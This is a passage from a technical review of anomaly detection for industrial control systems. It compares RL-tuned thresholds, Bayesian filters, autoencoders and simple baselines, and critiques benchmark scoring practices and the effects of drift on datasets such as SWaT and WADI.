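Koley, Adhikary and Dey (2021), in *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, used RL to adjust a chi-squared test while it runs. Their detector adds up the scores of the last l residuals from a Kalman filter:

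gₖ = Σ rᵢᵀ Σᵣ⁻¹ rᵢ, for i from k − l + 1 to k,

where Σᵣ is the residuals' normal covariance. With m sensors, g averages ml in normal operation. Koley and colleagues argue that false data always raise this average, although replacing readings with a smoothed copy could lower it.

At each step the agent receives the current residual, the sensor reading and the system's safe limits, and chooses both the threshold and the window length l. Its reward is

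w₁ × detection rate − w₂ × false-alarm rate,

with upper limits on the false-alarm rate and the window. Koley and colleagues trained it with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an RL algorithm that outputs a number directly instead of picking from a list of actions. A second agent supplied the attacks for training, and a third could take over the controls to bring the system back to its preferred range. They assumed an attacker who could alter sensor readings and control signals and who knew the current threshold and window.

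The only test system was a simulated vehicle controller, not an industrial plant. It keeps a vehicle on a set path and at a set speed, using one sensor that is read ten times a second. After 3,000 training episodes of 100 steps each, the detector reached a detection rate of 91% and an average false-alarm rate of 4%, which at that reading rate is a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average. The detector caught the attack before the vehicle left its preferred range, so the third agent never had to act.

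It's unclear how much of this comes from adapting the threshold. The agent chose a threshold of 12 when there was no attack. Koley and colleagues show in a graph that a fixed threshold of 12 would have missed many attack attempts, but they don't give the detection rate for that threshold. The comparison also favours the agent. For a window of four samples, the chi-squared distribution gives a false-alarm rate of 1.7% at a threshold of 12 and 4% at about 10, so a fixed threshold of 10 would have been a fairer baseline.

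During the attack, the agent started with a threshold of 1 and a window of four. At that setting, 91% of normal samples would also trigger an alarm, so an alarm alone is very weak evidence of an attack. The agent can lower the threshold at the right moment only if the residuals and readings already indicate an attack. In that case the agent does most of the detecting, and the chi-squared test adds little.

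### All the stages in one detector

*Adapting Noise-Driven PUF and AI for Secure WBG ICS* (Kelly and Chamon, 2025) comes closest to the full chain, but uses PCA instead of an autoencoder. Its proof of concept monitors power converters built from wide-bandgap (WBG) semiconductors such as silicon carbide. These converters commonly switch 50,000 to 250,000 times a second, versus 10,000 to 20,000 for ordinary silicon, and the resulting electrical noise can disturb nearby sensors. Because the noise differs slightly between devices, Kelly and Chamon use it as a hardware fingerprint, known as a physically unclonable function (PUF). They also use it as the input to their anomaly detector.

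The detector first measures the strength of the noise at frequencies near multiples of the switching rate, and PCA condenses these measurements. An RL agent then adjusts the threshold for calling them anomalous, with the reward

α × true positives − β × false positives.

Finally, a Bayesian update with exponential forgetting combines the results over time, so the learned threshold is applied before evidence accumulates.

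Kelly and Chamon simulated ten devices by varying the properties of their components. They tested electromagnetic interference, tampered readings that stayed within the usual noise, and a rogue device posing as a genuine sensor. They assumed that the attacker couldn't copy a device's fingerprint and hadn't touched the training data. The table compares the combined method with a fixed threshold:

| | Fixed threshold | Combined method |
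|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.1% | 95.3% |
| False-positive rate | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| Delay | 5.0 ms | 0.8 ms |

The original labels the combined method's results "Tampering", apparently by mistake. Recall was between 92% and 94% for the three attacks, and precision was between 96% and 99%. The accuracy of 95.3% is inconsistent with this recall and the true-negative rate of 95.2%, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two and can't exceed both. The gap is tiny, but the numbers may come from different tests.

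The combined method's shorter delay is also odd. Comparing a number with a fixed threshold takes almost no computation, yet it took six times as long as the whole combined method, and Kelly and Chamon don't explain why. About 90% of 500 trials finished within 1 millisecond.

Cutting false positives by nearly two-thirds is a large improvement, but a rate of 4.8% is still high for a detector that makes a decision every 10 milliseconds. It would raise about five false alarms a second in normal operation.

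Kelly and Chamon credit the Bayesian update with reducing false positives and RL with improving adaptation, but they did not test the detector with either part removed. They acknowledge that classical tests such as CUSUM need less computing power and are easier to calibrate, but leave a comparison with them to future work. They also did not test the detector against adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker designs inputs to mislead the model.

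All the detection results come from simulation. Early measurements on real converters showed that the noise changes with temperature, which could make both the fingerprint and the detector less reliable. Even if the method works on hardware, it relies on noise that changes far too quickly for a historian storing one value a second to capture, so the result is of little use for judging anomaly detection in ordinary plant telemetry.

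### Which parts earn their place?

The obvious test is to remove one part at a time. *COGNOS* does this for a neural network combined with a Kalman filter. During training, a penalty pushes the network's residuals towards independent Gaussian noise. A filter then smooths the residuals, but follows them almost immediately when a chi-squared test shows a sudden change. These are the F1 scores with KAN-AD, one of the networks tested:

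| | GECCO (drinking water) | MSL (spacecraft) | PSM (servers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.474 | 0.812 | 0.895 |
| With the training penalty | 0.344 | 0.870 | 0.916 |
| With the filter | 0.474 | 0.808 | 0.943 |
| With both | 0.747 | 0.917 | 0.974 |

Each part alone gave mixed results, but the two together did best on all three datasets. This fits the argument about correlation, since the filter helped most reliably once training had made the residuals more independent. The F1 scores here count events, so they can't be compared with sample-by-sample scores. Measures that reward flagging an entire anomaly improved much less and sometimes fell, because the method responds mainly to the start of an anomaly.

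The combination also adds a delay, because *COGNOS* steadies the residuals by averaging the reconstructions from every window that contains a reading. With 128-sample windows, the final score arrives 127 samples late, or about two minutes at one sample a second. A shorter wait makes the scores less stable.

These results and those of NSIBF, where adding a filter to the same networks also raised F1, make a reasonable case for combining a learned model with a filter. The case for adding RL is much weaker. Yar, Lail and Shah (2026), in *ASTRO*, trained a deep Q-network to set the threshold for a neural detector on SWaT. At each step the agent could raise the threshold by 0.01, lower it by 0.01 or leave it unchanged, and its reward was the F1 on labelled data. The final threshold was 0.51, close to the usual default of 0.50.

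At a spacing of 0.01, there are only 101 thresholds between 0 and 1, so a short loop could have tried them all. The threshold also stays fixed once training ends. Yar and colleagues report that their threshold improved both precision and recall over fixed thresholds, but raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 can't improve recall, because a higher threshold never flags more samples. On SWaT's attack-free recording, the detector flagged about 20,000 of 496,800 samples, or 4%.

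These rewards also require labels. Sanami and Aghdam (2025), in *Calibrated Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time-series using Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for real labels by adding synthetic oscillations and sensor drift to aero-engine data. Their agent uses these examples to learn a boundary between normal and abnormal samples in an autoencoder's latent code. They also treat the quarter of samples with the most uncertain codes as abnormal, regardless of how many real faults there are, so the boundary depends partly on that fixed proportion.

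Every added stage also brings settings that engineers have to choose and justify: a starting probability, likelihood ratios, a forgetting rate, and the agent's rewards. Checking each stage separately isn't enough. When the agent moves the threshold, the false-alarm rate changes from the one the filter's theory predicts, so engineers have to measure it with the agent running. The agent's inputs also need protection, since false readings could mislead both the plant model and the agent that sets its threshold.

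For most plants, it would be sensible to model normal operation well first, then accumulate the model's residuals with CUSUM or a Bayesian update, and set the threshold from recordings of that operation. An RL agent is worth adding only if it catches more anomalies than this simpler detector at the same false-alarm rate. Neither Koley and colleagues nor Kelly and Chamon made that comparison.

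## What benchmark scores show

Published F1 scores on SWaT range from below 0.3 to above 0.9, and many of the highest come from complex neural networks. The evidence that these networks detect attacks better than simple methods do is much weaker than the scores suggest, partly because many researchers count hits in a way that gives even random guesses an F1 above 0.9.

### One lucky alarm, one whole attack

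Under point adjustment, the method Feng and Tian used to score NSIBF, one flagged sample counts as detecting the whole attack, while each falsely flagged sample outside an attack still counts separately. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scoring methods, gives the usual reason: an operator who gets one alert can examine the data around it and find the rest of the anomaly.

That may be a fair description of an operator's job, but it makes long attacks very easy to hit by luck. In an attack of 100 samples, one flagged sample raises recall from 1% to 100%. A detector that flags 1% of samples at random has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of hitting at least one of them. More generally, suppose a detector flags each sample with probability q, every attack lasts L samples, and attacks make up a share γ of the data. Its scores after adjustment should be about

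recall = 1 − (1 − q)ᴸ, precision = γ · recall / (γ · recall + (1 − γ) · q).

Point-adjusted scoring counts every sample in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Under this rule, if each attack lasts 1,000 samples and attacks make up 12% of the data, flagging 0.5% of samples at random gives 99% recall, 96% precision and an F1 score of 0.98.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tried this on real recordings. They gave every sample a random score between 0 and 1 and compared the result with seven published detectors. They also tried two baselines that learn nothing about the plant. One uses the size of the scaled readings as the anomaly score, and the other uses the error of a network with random, untrained weights. These are the F1 scores, with three of the seven detectors:

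| | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, not adjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, not adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| Size of the readings | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.353 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.429 | 0.232 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.417 | 0.223 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.57 |

With point adjustment, the random scores beat all seven detectors on both datasets. Without it, they do about as well as a detector that flags every sample.

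The other two baselines are a stronger challenge to deep learning because they do well even without point adjustment. On SWaT, only USAD and GDN (a network that learns which sensors are related) beat both baselines, USAD by 0.002 and GDN by 0.021. On WADI, only GDN beat both, though by a wide margin. The baselines work because many attacks push a reading far outside its usual range, and an untrained network's output is close to zero, so its error is roughly the size of the reading. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since Kim and colleagues took some of the detectors' scores from earlier papers.

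Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already found the same problem in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*. Their random detector reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.917 on SWaT and 0.961 on WADI, while the best detector in their study reached 0.869 and 0.957. The random detector achieved its WADI score by flagging only 0.17% of the samples.

They proposed a composite F1 instead, which counts precision by sample but recall by attack. A detector still gets full credit for catching an attack once, but hundreds of credited samples no longer outweigh its false alarms. With this metric, the random detector scores 0.122 on SWaT and the best detector 0.695. Kim and colleagues suggest keeping point adjustment but applying it only when the detector has flagged more than K% of an attack. When scores are averaged over all values of K, a trained network gets 0.88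 on SWaT and random guessing gets 0.41. A third variant in *Navigating the Metric Maze* gives credit only if the first alarm comes within a set number of samples, which also discourages late detection.

Another remedy is to subtract what luck would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a correction from research on clustering:

corrected score = (score − random score) / (best possible score − random score).

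The paper applies this idea to a different measure, but it also works for the F1 scores in the table above. On SWaT, GDN's adjusted F1 of 0.935 becomes −1.1, which is worse than random, and its unadjusted F1 of 0.81 becomes 0.76.

### Thresholds, splits and labels

Many researchers also choose the threshold that gives the best score on the test data. In Garg and colleagues' study, the top detector had a composite F1 of 0.695 on SWaT with the best possible threshold, but 0.571 with a threshold that flagged exactly as many samples as there were attack samples. On WADI the gap was much smaller, 0.530 against 0.511. The second threshold also relies on the test labels, as does the 12% cut-off in Zhang and colleagues' RL study.

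Reporting the best of several runs can also raise a score through luck. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested random detectors on the measures that have replaced point adjustment, using six benchmarks that include none of the four ICS datasets. In a single run, random detectors scored badly on all of these measures. But on affiliation-F1, the best of three random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the recordings. On measures related to AUC, this took about 9 to 11 attempts. On measures based on precision and recall, including the K% rule, random detectors mostly scored low however many attempts they had.

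Random splits cause a different problem by putting near-copies of test windows in the training set. Plant readings one second apart are nearly identical, and at one reading per second, two 20-sample windows that start one second apart share 19 samples. If 70% of all windows are randomly assigned to training, about 91% of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A detector can then score well by matching test windows to these neighbours. Splitting the recording in time order avoids most of this overlap.

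Even a clean split between training and test data doesn't help if both contain the same types of attack. *A False Sense of Security?* reports that many industrial detectors with detection rates above 99% were trained on labelled attacks and then tested on the same types. Their performance on unfamiliar attacks remains unclear. Autoencoders trained only on normal data don't have this problem, but most of the RL agents described earlier need labels.

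The labels can be wrong. Kim and colleagues plotted windows from SWaT and found that some labelled as attacks looked more like normal operation than like the other attacks. The label covers the whole attack period, even if the attacker interfered only intermittently, so a detector can lose recall for raising no alarm when nothing unusual was happening.

Wu and Keogh (2020) argued in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* that much of the recent progress may be an illusion. They described four flaws in popular datasets from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a set of computer servers: the anomalies are often too easy to find, there are too many of them, some labels are wrong, and anomalies tend to come near the end of a recording.

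To test how easy the anomalies were, Wu and Keogh looked for a single line of basic code that would find them. One version flags any jump larger than a fixed size b:

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > b.

Single lines of code of this kind solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series. They solved 97 of the 100 series in A2, so it means very little that RLAD classified every sample in that set correctly. On A1, the other Yahoo set used to test RL, they solved 44 of 67.

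These lines aren't usable detectors, because Wu and Keogh searched for settings that solved each series. The result shows how easy those series are to solve. It doesn't necessarily apply to SWaT or WADI, which they didn't examine. However, they also object to benchmarks with too many anomalies, preferring exactly one per test recording, and this objection fits SWaT, where 12% of test samples are attacks.

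Some researchers have changed how they evaluate detectors. *PaAno* (2026), for example, does not use point adjustment and tests on TSB-AD, a benchmark whose creators corrected inconsistent labels.

### What simple detectors can do

Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, reviewed 70 detectors tested on SWaT, WADI or HAI and found that nobody had evaluated very simple checks by themselves. They built four, each of which watches one signal at a time:

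- whether the value leaves the range seen in training
- whether it rises or falls too steeply
- whether it stays in one state for too long or too short a time
- whether the mix of recent values looks unusual

To avoid false alarms, the first check widens each learned range by half its width at both ends. If a tank level stayed between 500 and 800 millimetres during training, the check raises an alarm below 350 or above 950. This method is crude, but it needs no tuning, and an operator can see at once which signal caused the alarm.

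On four datasets, these checks detected more attacks than the complex detectors did on average. That average includes weak detectors, so the best complex ones may still detect more. Wolsing and colleagues also found that many of the attacks in SWaT push a signal outside its normal range, freeze it or change it abruptly. The checks are well suited to such attacks but are unlikely to detect an attacker who keeps each signal within its usual range and rate of change.

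In *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, Sobonski and Roedig (2024) simulated attacks on a model of a factory autoclave, a heated pressure vessel. They compared an autoencoder with simpler methods, including a support vector machine and two methods that group similar samples. The simple methods performed very well without needing many examples of attacks. Changes in the surrounding conditions caused much more trouble. The results support trying simple methods first, but they are weaker evidence that such methods would be enough for a water plant, which has far more interacting parts than a simulated autoclave.

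Garg and colleagues' study is more informative about why simple models do well, because it separates the model from the scoring rule. They combined ten models with four ways of turning errors into an anomaly score and ran them on seven datasets. The winner was a set of small autoencoders, one for each signal. These are the average composite F1 scores for some of the models with the same scoring rule:

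| Model | SWaT | WADI | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder per signal | 0.571 | 0.511 | 0.545 |
| One autoencoder for all signals | 0.448 | 0.564 | 0.504 |
| PCA | 0.531 | 0.375 | 0.473 |
| Raw readings | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.407 |

Autoencoders trained separately on each signal can't learn relations between signals, such as that a running pump should produce flow, yet learning these relations is one of the main reasons to use autoencoders. Garg and colleagues suggest that comparing signals gains little on these datasets because most anomalies make a signal depart from its own past behaviour. They expect relations between signals to matter more in plants that switch between operating states. The winning method's lead over raw readings was statistically significant, but its lead over PCA wasn't.

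The scoring rule often mattered more than the model. For the separate autoencoders on SWaT, changing only the rule moved composite F1 between about 0.1 and about 0.6. The two best rules compared each error with the recent average and spread of errors on that signal, instead of with fixed values from training. When a paper introduces a new network and a new scoring rule together, it can be easy to attribute the rule's success to the network.

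Fung, Srinarasi and colleagues (2022), whose code is public as *ICS Anomaly Detection Test Suite*, trained networks of several types and sizes on BATADAL, SWaT and WADI. They tuned each detector's threshold for one measure of performance, then scored it on others. The type and size of network made little difference to performance, and many published networks were larger than they needed to be. The best detector changed when Fung and colleagues replaced sample-by-sample F1 with measures that compare whole alarms with whole attacks. They also point out that some of SWaT's labelled attacks never worked as intended, and recommend removing them.

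They recommend shuffling the normal data before setting some aside for validation, because a plant behaves differently from one day to the next. The training data then covers more of the plant's normal operation, but the validation samples closely resemble the training samples, so a threshold chosen on the validation samples may be too low for a new day.

In *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek (2026) compared five networks on SWaT but included no simple baseline. They used the first 70% of the data for training, the next 15% for validation and the rest for testing. A convolutional autoencoder had the best F1, 0.509, and the worst was 0.256. A network combining convolutional and LSTM layers had the highest AUC, 0.797, but an F1 of only 0.315, so the ranking depends on the measure.

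All five networks classified between 92% and 94% of samples correctly, but a detector that never raises an alarm is right 88% of the time on SWaT's usual test recording. Accuracy can therefore be high even when F1 is only 0.509. The results don't include PCA or a range check, so they don't show whether 0.509 is an improvement on a simpler method.

### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods on process faults, whereas the recordings discussed so far mostly contain staged attacks. The data come from NoBOOM, a 2025 collection of chemical-process recordings, and cover three scenarios on one small distillation plant in Germany. The plant distilled plain water, a mixture of butanol and water, or poly(oxymethylene) ethers (OME). It has 34 sensors and actuators, recorded every 30 seconds. The faults include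 clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operator mistakes, some of which the team caused deliberately.

The methods averaged an F1 of 0.532 on this plant, compared with 0.859 on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since the 1990s. Hartung and colleagues say the gap arises because real faults develop gradually, real sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier, and the controllers compensate for a fault as it grows. A blocked pipe, for example, might show up as extra heating power while the temperature stays normal. The simulation also seems very easy, since the paper cites a result in which an untrained network scored above 0.93 on it.

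Of the 30 methods, 26 were deep networks and four were simple:

| F1 | Butanol | OME | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best deep network | 0.624 | 0.718 | 0.531 |
| Best simple method | 0.588 | 0.666 | 0.433 |
| Average of all 30 | 0.538 | 0.629 | 0.428 |

Deep networks came first in all three scenarios, by 0.036 to 0.098. But the comparison favours them, because the best of 26 attempts is more likely to score well by chance than the best of four. The winning network also changed between scenarios, and no single method averaged more than 0.590. An engineer who picks one network in advance can expect a smaller lead, or perhaps none.

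The scores also look less impressive beside a trivial baseline. Anomalies make up 41% of the test samples for butanol, 36% for OME and 25% for water, so a detector that flags everything would get F1 scores of 0.58, 0.53 and 0.40 if F1 were calculated sample by sample. Hartung and colleagues use a version of F1 based on the overlap between alarms and anomalies, so these baselines aren't strictly comparable with their scores, but the comparison suggests that many of the 30 methods learned little of use. This may be partly because about a fifth of the training samples for water and a quarter of those for butanol were anomalous, which hinders any method that learns normal operation from them.

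### The reply from deep learning

Researchers who build deep models can accept most of these criticisms and still defend the models. In Kim and colleagues' own table, GDN beats the baselines on both plants without point adjustment, by more than 0.2 on WADI. Hartung and colleagues found that a deep network did best in every scenario. They expect deep networks to improve further and consider the simple methods close to their limit. Wu and Keogh accept that a complex detector may be useful even if its test data were too easy.

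Range checks score well on SWaT because many of its attacks are obvious. A model that has learned the relations between signals should detect subtler attacks better, but the usual datasets contain too few of them to confirm this.

Boggia and colleagues report the most striking result in favour of deep networks. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when alarms match the labels perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated. On SWaT, raw readings scored 0.000 and USAD scored 0.838. The iTransformer, a network that uses attention to compare signals rather than moments in time, scored 0.964.

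There are several reasons to treat that number with caution. Boggia and colleagues chose the iTransformer settings that gave the best MCC on each dataset, and they cut SWaT to a tenth of its size because most of the models had difficulty with the full recording. The scores may also be point-adjusted. On SMD, the server dataset, they got 0.924 from raw readings, which is close to the F1 of 0.896 that Kim and colleagues got from raw readings with point adjustment. Without it, Kim and colleagues got only 0.494.

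Together, these studies suggest that the best deep models modestly outperform simple ones on some plants, including WADI and perhaps the distillation plant, but have little or no advantage on SWaT. Consistent with this, Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder beat PCA on WADI but lost to it on SWaT.

### Why the scores don't belong in one ranking

Gümüş and colleagues scored 0.509, while Kim and colleagues got 0.781 from raw readings. The two studies chose thresholds differently and probably tested on different attacks, so the gap doesn't show that deep learning makes detection worse.

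The way of counting alone can change a score completely. Take an invented recording with five attacks of 100 samples each. A detector flags 20 samples in each of four attacks, misses the fifth, and flags 40 normal samples:

| Way of counting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample by sample | 67% | 16% | 0.26 |
| Composite | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Point adjustment | 91% | 80% | 0.85 |

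The alarms are identical in all three rows, but a reader who saw the 0.26 in one paper and the 0.85 in another would assume the second detector was far better.

Papers also use different test data under the same dataset name. In Garg and colleagues' version of SWaT, only 4.65% of test samples are attacks and no attack lasts longer than 28 minutes, so they apparently left out the ten-hour attack. Kim and colleagues used a version in which 12.33% of test samples are attacks. Flagging every sample as an attack gives an F1 of 0.09 on the first version and 0.22 on the second.

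The choice of threshold can matter even more. Kim and colleagues report an F1 of 0.781 for raw readings, while Boggia and colleagues report an MCC of zero, probably because Kim's team picked the best threshold for the test data and Boggia's relied on an automatic rule. TranAD, the transformer whose F1 of 0.825 on SWaT came close to that of the divergence method, also has an MCC of zero in Boggia and colleagues' results, where it failed to reconstruct the data at all. These differences are much larger than the gaps of a few points that papers usually report between detectors. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it remains unclear which methods perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

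Scores are worth comparing only within a study that gives every detector the same samples, the same rule for setting thresholds and the same way of counting detections. No public study appears to do this for autoencoders, Bayesian filters and reinforcement learning (RL) on the same plant data. Neither Wolsing and colleagues' review nor Hartung and colleagues' set of 30 methods has a category for filters or RL, although the review left out supervised methods, which would exclude most RL agents anyway.

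Some studies cover two of the three methods. Feng and Tian compared a Bayesian filter with the reconstruction error of the same neural networks on SWaT and WADI, but they used point adjustment. Zhang and colleagues compared an RL agent with USAD on SWaT, but the agent probably learned from the attacks in the test recording. A fair three-way test on SWaT would need to train the agent on some of the attacks and exclude those from every detector's test data. It should also include PCA and a range check, since either might score highest.

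## Whether a model of normal operation stays valid as the plant changes

Benchmark recordings last from days to about a year, but plants run for decades, and their normal readings change over that time. Drift is a lasting change in normal operation after training. It usually causes false alarms because the detector still compares new readings with how the plant used to run.

### Why normal readings shift

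*GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah et al., 2023) describes a working drinking-water plant that draws from a river and has 480 sensors. In winter, cold, clear water flows in from under the ice. The spring thaw brings more water, sediment and organic matter, and summer rain can do the same. Sensors get dirty over several weeks, and their readings stabilize again after operators clean them. The sensors don't measure some influences, such as a fire in the town that suddenly increases demand.

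The plant also reverses its flow several times a day to wash the filters, which changes the range of valid readings. A model can learn that cycle from a few days of data, but it can't learn seasonal changes from SWaT's seven days of normal operation.

Other changes come from the equipment and the people who run it. If operators raise a tank's set point, the level that the controller aims for, normal readings may leave their old range. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) adds replaced devices, new firmware and worn parts, and reports shifts within the benchmarks. SWaT's conductivity sensor AIT-201 read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data, but between 168 and 267 in the test data. The backup pump P-102 never ran in the training data but ran later in normal operation. In WADI, one flow meter's highest reading rose from 2.3 to 3.3 cubic metres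 an hour. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) mentions a WADI channel that was recalibrated between recordings.

### How drift affects the score

A harmless change can swamp a detector that uses the covariance-weighted score e, which measures residuals against their normal mean μ and covariance Σ. With p signals, e averages p/2 in normal operation. If drift moves the average residual by δ without changing its spread, the average becomes

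p/2 + ½ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ.

Suppose one sensor's residual normally has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and a recalibration adds a lasting offset of 10 millimetres to it. The average score rises from 0.5 to 50.5, so nearly every sample exceeds the old threshold.

Engineers can respond in three ways:

- Retrain the model, so that its expected values match the new readings.
- Keep the model but re-estimate μ and Σ from recent residuals. For a Kalman filter, this can also mean re-estimating the noise covariances Q and R.
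- Keep both and move the threshold.

Moving the threshold takes the least work, but it leaves the score distorted. In the example, an attacker who lowers the reading by 5 millimetres cuts the residual from 10 to 5 and the score from about 50 to about 12.5. The attack now scores lower than normal operation, so raising the threshold can't fix the problem.

A Bayesian filter adapts a little by itself, because its corrections let it follow a slow change in a tank's level. But its matrices usually stay fixed, so a new pump or a noisier sensor can still make its innovations larger than predicted.

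Reinforcement learning (RL) agents that raise alarms need new labels to adapt, but RL can also learn to predict sensors without labels. Janjua and colleagues trained networks to estimate a discounted sum of future readings,

oₜ₊₁ + γ oₜ₊₂ + γ² oₜ₊₃ + …,

where o is a sensor reading and takes the place of the reward. Each new reading moves the previous estimate vₜ towards oₜ₊₁ + γvₜ₊₁, so the predictor can keep learning while the plant runs.

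Predictors for water temperature and filter pressure were trained on data from November and run on the first week of December. A frozen version and one that kept learning both started far from the correct values, and only the one that kept learning closed the gap. With four days of training and one day of testing, the frozen version predicted well. This is good evidence that continued learning helps prediction, but not that it helps anomaly detection. A predictor that adjusts to December's water may also adjust to false readings if they last long enough.

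### Deciding what to learn from

Retraining requires someone to decide which new data are normal, and in DAICS a technician does this. The detector forecasts sensor readings with a neural network, and when the technician marks an alarm as false, it retrains only the last layers for the group of sensors concerned. This uses 32 samples and takes less than a second. For pumps and valves, DAICS keeps a list of normal combinations of settings and adds the new one. It also adjusts the threshold continuously, using another small network that predicts the size of the next errors.

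Retraining on confirmed false alarms cut the number of false alarms from 1,251 to 645 on SWaT and from 684 to 226 on WADI. F1 rose from 0.777 to 0.889 on SWaT and from 0.562 to 0.804 on WADI. Abdelaty and colleagues calculate that the technician would still have to step in 6.6 times an hour on SWaT and 5.3 times an hour on WADI. On SWaT, ignoring alarms shorter than five seconds reduces this to about two an hour, with 33 of the 36 attacks still detected. Raising the cutoff to 20 seconds reduces it to about one an hour, but only 28 attacks are detected. The results also depend on a technician who recognises false alarms correctly, and on settings chosen to give the best F1 on these datasets.

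Other methods choose the new data automatically. One of them, M2N2, learns from samples that the detector classifies as normal. This excludes false alarms, which are the most useful samples for updating the detector. The later *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) looks for probable false alarms instead. It compares the autoencoder's code for each flagged window with the codes for normal validation windows that also scored above the threshold, and adds the window to the training data if the codes are close enough. The original network stays fixed, and small added modules learn to correct its input and output.

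On SWaT, CANDI raised AUC from 0.827 to about 0.89, no better than M2N2. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of validation samples, CANDI raised F1 from 0.291 to 0.752, while M2N2 reached 0.711. Since F1 improved far more than AUC, much of the benefit probably came from realigning the scores with the threshold.

Some tests of retraining assume that the new normal data has already been chosen correctly. *iADCPS* (2025) divides the test recordings into blocks of 4,000 samples, uses 1,000 from each block to stand in for new normal data, and tests on the rest. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a perfect choice would be enough. It compares a frozen autoencoder with a copy that updates itself using only samples labelled normal, which no working plant could do. The comparison covers 180 settings, which combine nine datasets, four training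 configurations and five random seeds.

Detection clearly improved in only 90 of them, and in 27 when the autoencoder chose its own samples by their scores. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, changed by anything from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 58. Results were much better for water systems. With perfect labels, detection improved in every setting on SWaT, PUMP and the drinking-water dataset GECCO, with an average gain of 12 points on SWaT.

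The updates reduced the reconstruction error on the samples used, as intended. But a lower error on normal data is poor evidence that retraining has improved detection, because an update can also reduce the error on anomalies, and detection improves only if anomalies rank higher relative to normal samples.

### A detector made of equations

GeCo is a detector that learns equations instead of a neural network. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, fit one equation per signal, which predicts the next value from the current one and up to three other signals. The program tries every combination as a sum and as a product, and keeps the equation with the smallest squared error. For the first tank in SWaT it found

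LIT-101ₜ = 1.0 · LIT-101ₜ₋₁ + 0.192 · FIT-101ₜ₋₁ − 0.197 · FIT-201ₜ₋₁ + 0.009,

where FIT-101 and FIT-201 measure the flow in and out. This is the mass balance of a tank, recovered from data alone. If the meters read in cubic metres an hour, the coefficient 0.192 corresponds to a base of about 1.45 square metres.

GeCo then runs a CUSUM test on each signal's prediction errors. It detected 86% of the attacks in SWaT with four false alarms and 79% of those in WADI with none, but it flagged only 32% of WADI's attack samples. Wolsing and colleagues didn't count alarms within a minute of an attack as false, and they tuned the CUSUM test separately for each dataset.

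Wolsing and colleagues acknowledge that GeCo may need retraining when the process changes. Training takes 3.6 minutes for BATADAL and 15 hours for SWaT, but 47 days for WADI, even on a machine that runs 128 calculations at once. A plant of WADI's size could change again before the training finished. Recalculating only the coefficients of the existing equations should take about 15 minutes, since one fit takes seven seconds, but they don't test this.

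### Five detectors under drift

Shi and colleagues test most directly how drift affects different kinds of detector. They took saved residuals from five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. The detectors were GeCo, NSIBF (a Bayesian filter), TranAD, GDN and FuSAGNet (which combines forecasting with reconstruction). They scored all the residuals with e, using a mean and covariance from normal training data, and they call this mean and covariance the reference.

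A threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores should flag about 1% of later normal samples. On SWaT, it flagged between 78.3% and 80.3% of them for GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF, and 1.3% for GeCo.

Shi and colleagues don't identify the cause of the shift. The shift may not affect GeCo, because its equations start from a signal's last value, so a lasting offset mostly cancels out. If AIT-201 settles at 200 instead of 260, its reading still barely changes from one second to the next.

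The table shows each detector's AUC with the original reference. The number in brackets is the change in AUC when Shi and colleagues kept re-estimating the reference from recent residuals.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSIBF | 0.836 (−0.002) | 0.886 (−0.063) | 0.838 (−0.013) |
| TranAD | 0.428 (−0.037) | 0.583 (+0.204) | 0.907 (−0.063) |
| GDN | 0.814 (−0.012) | 0.450 (+0.335) | 0.889 (−0.054) |
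| FuSAGNet | 0.848 (+0.073) | 0.458 (+0.316) | 0.897 (−0.086) |
| GeCo | 0.887 (−0.369) | 0.675 (−0.097) | 0.865 (−0.003) |

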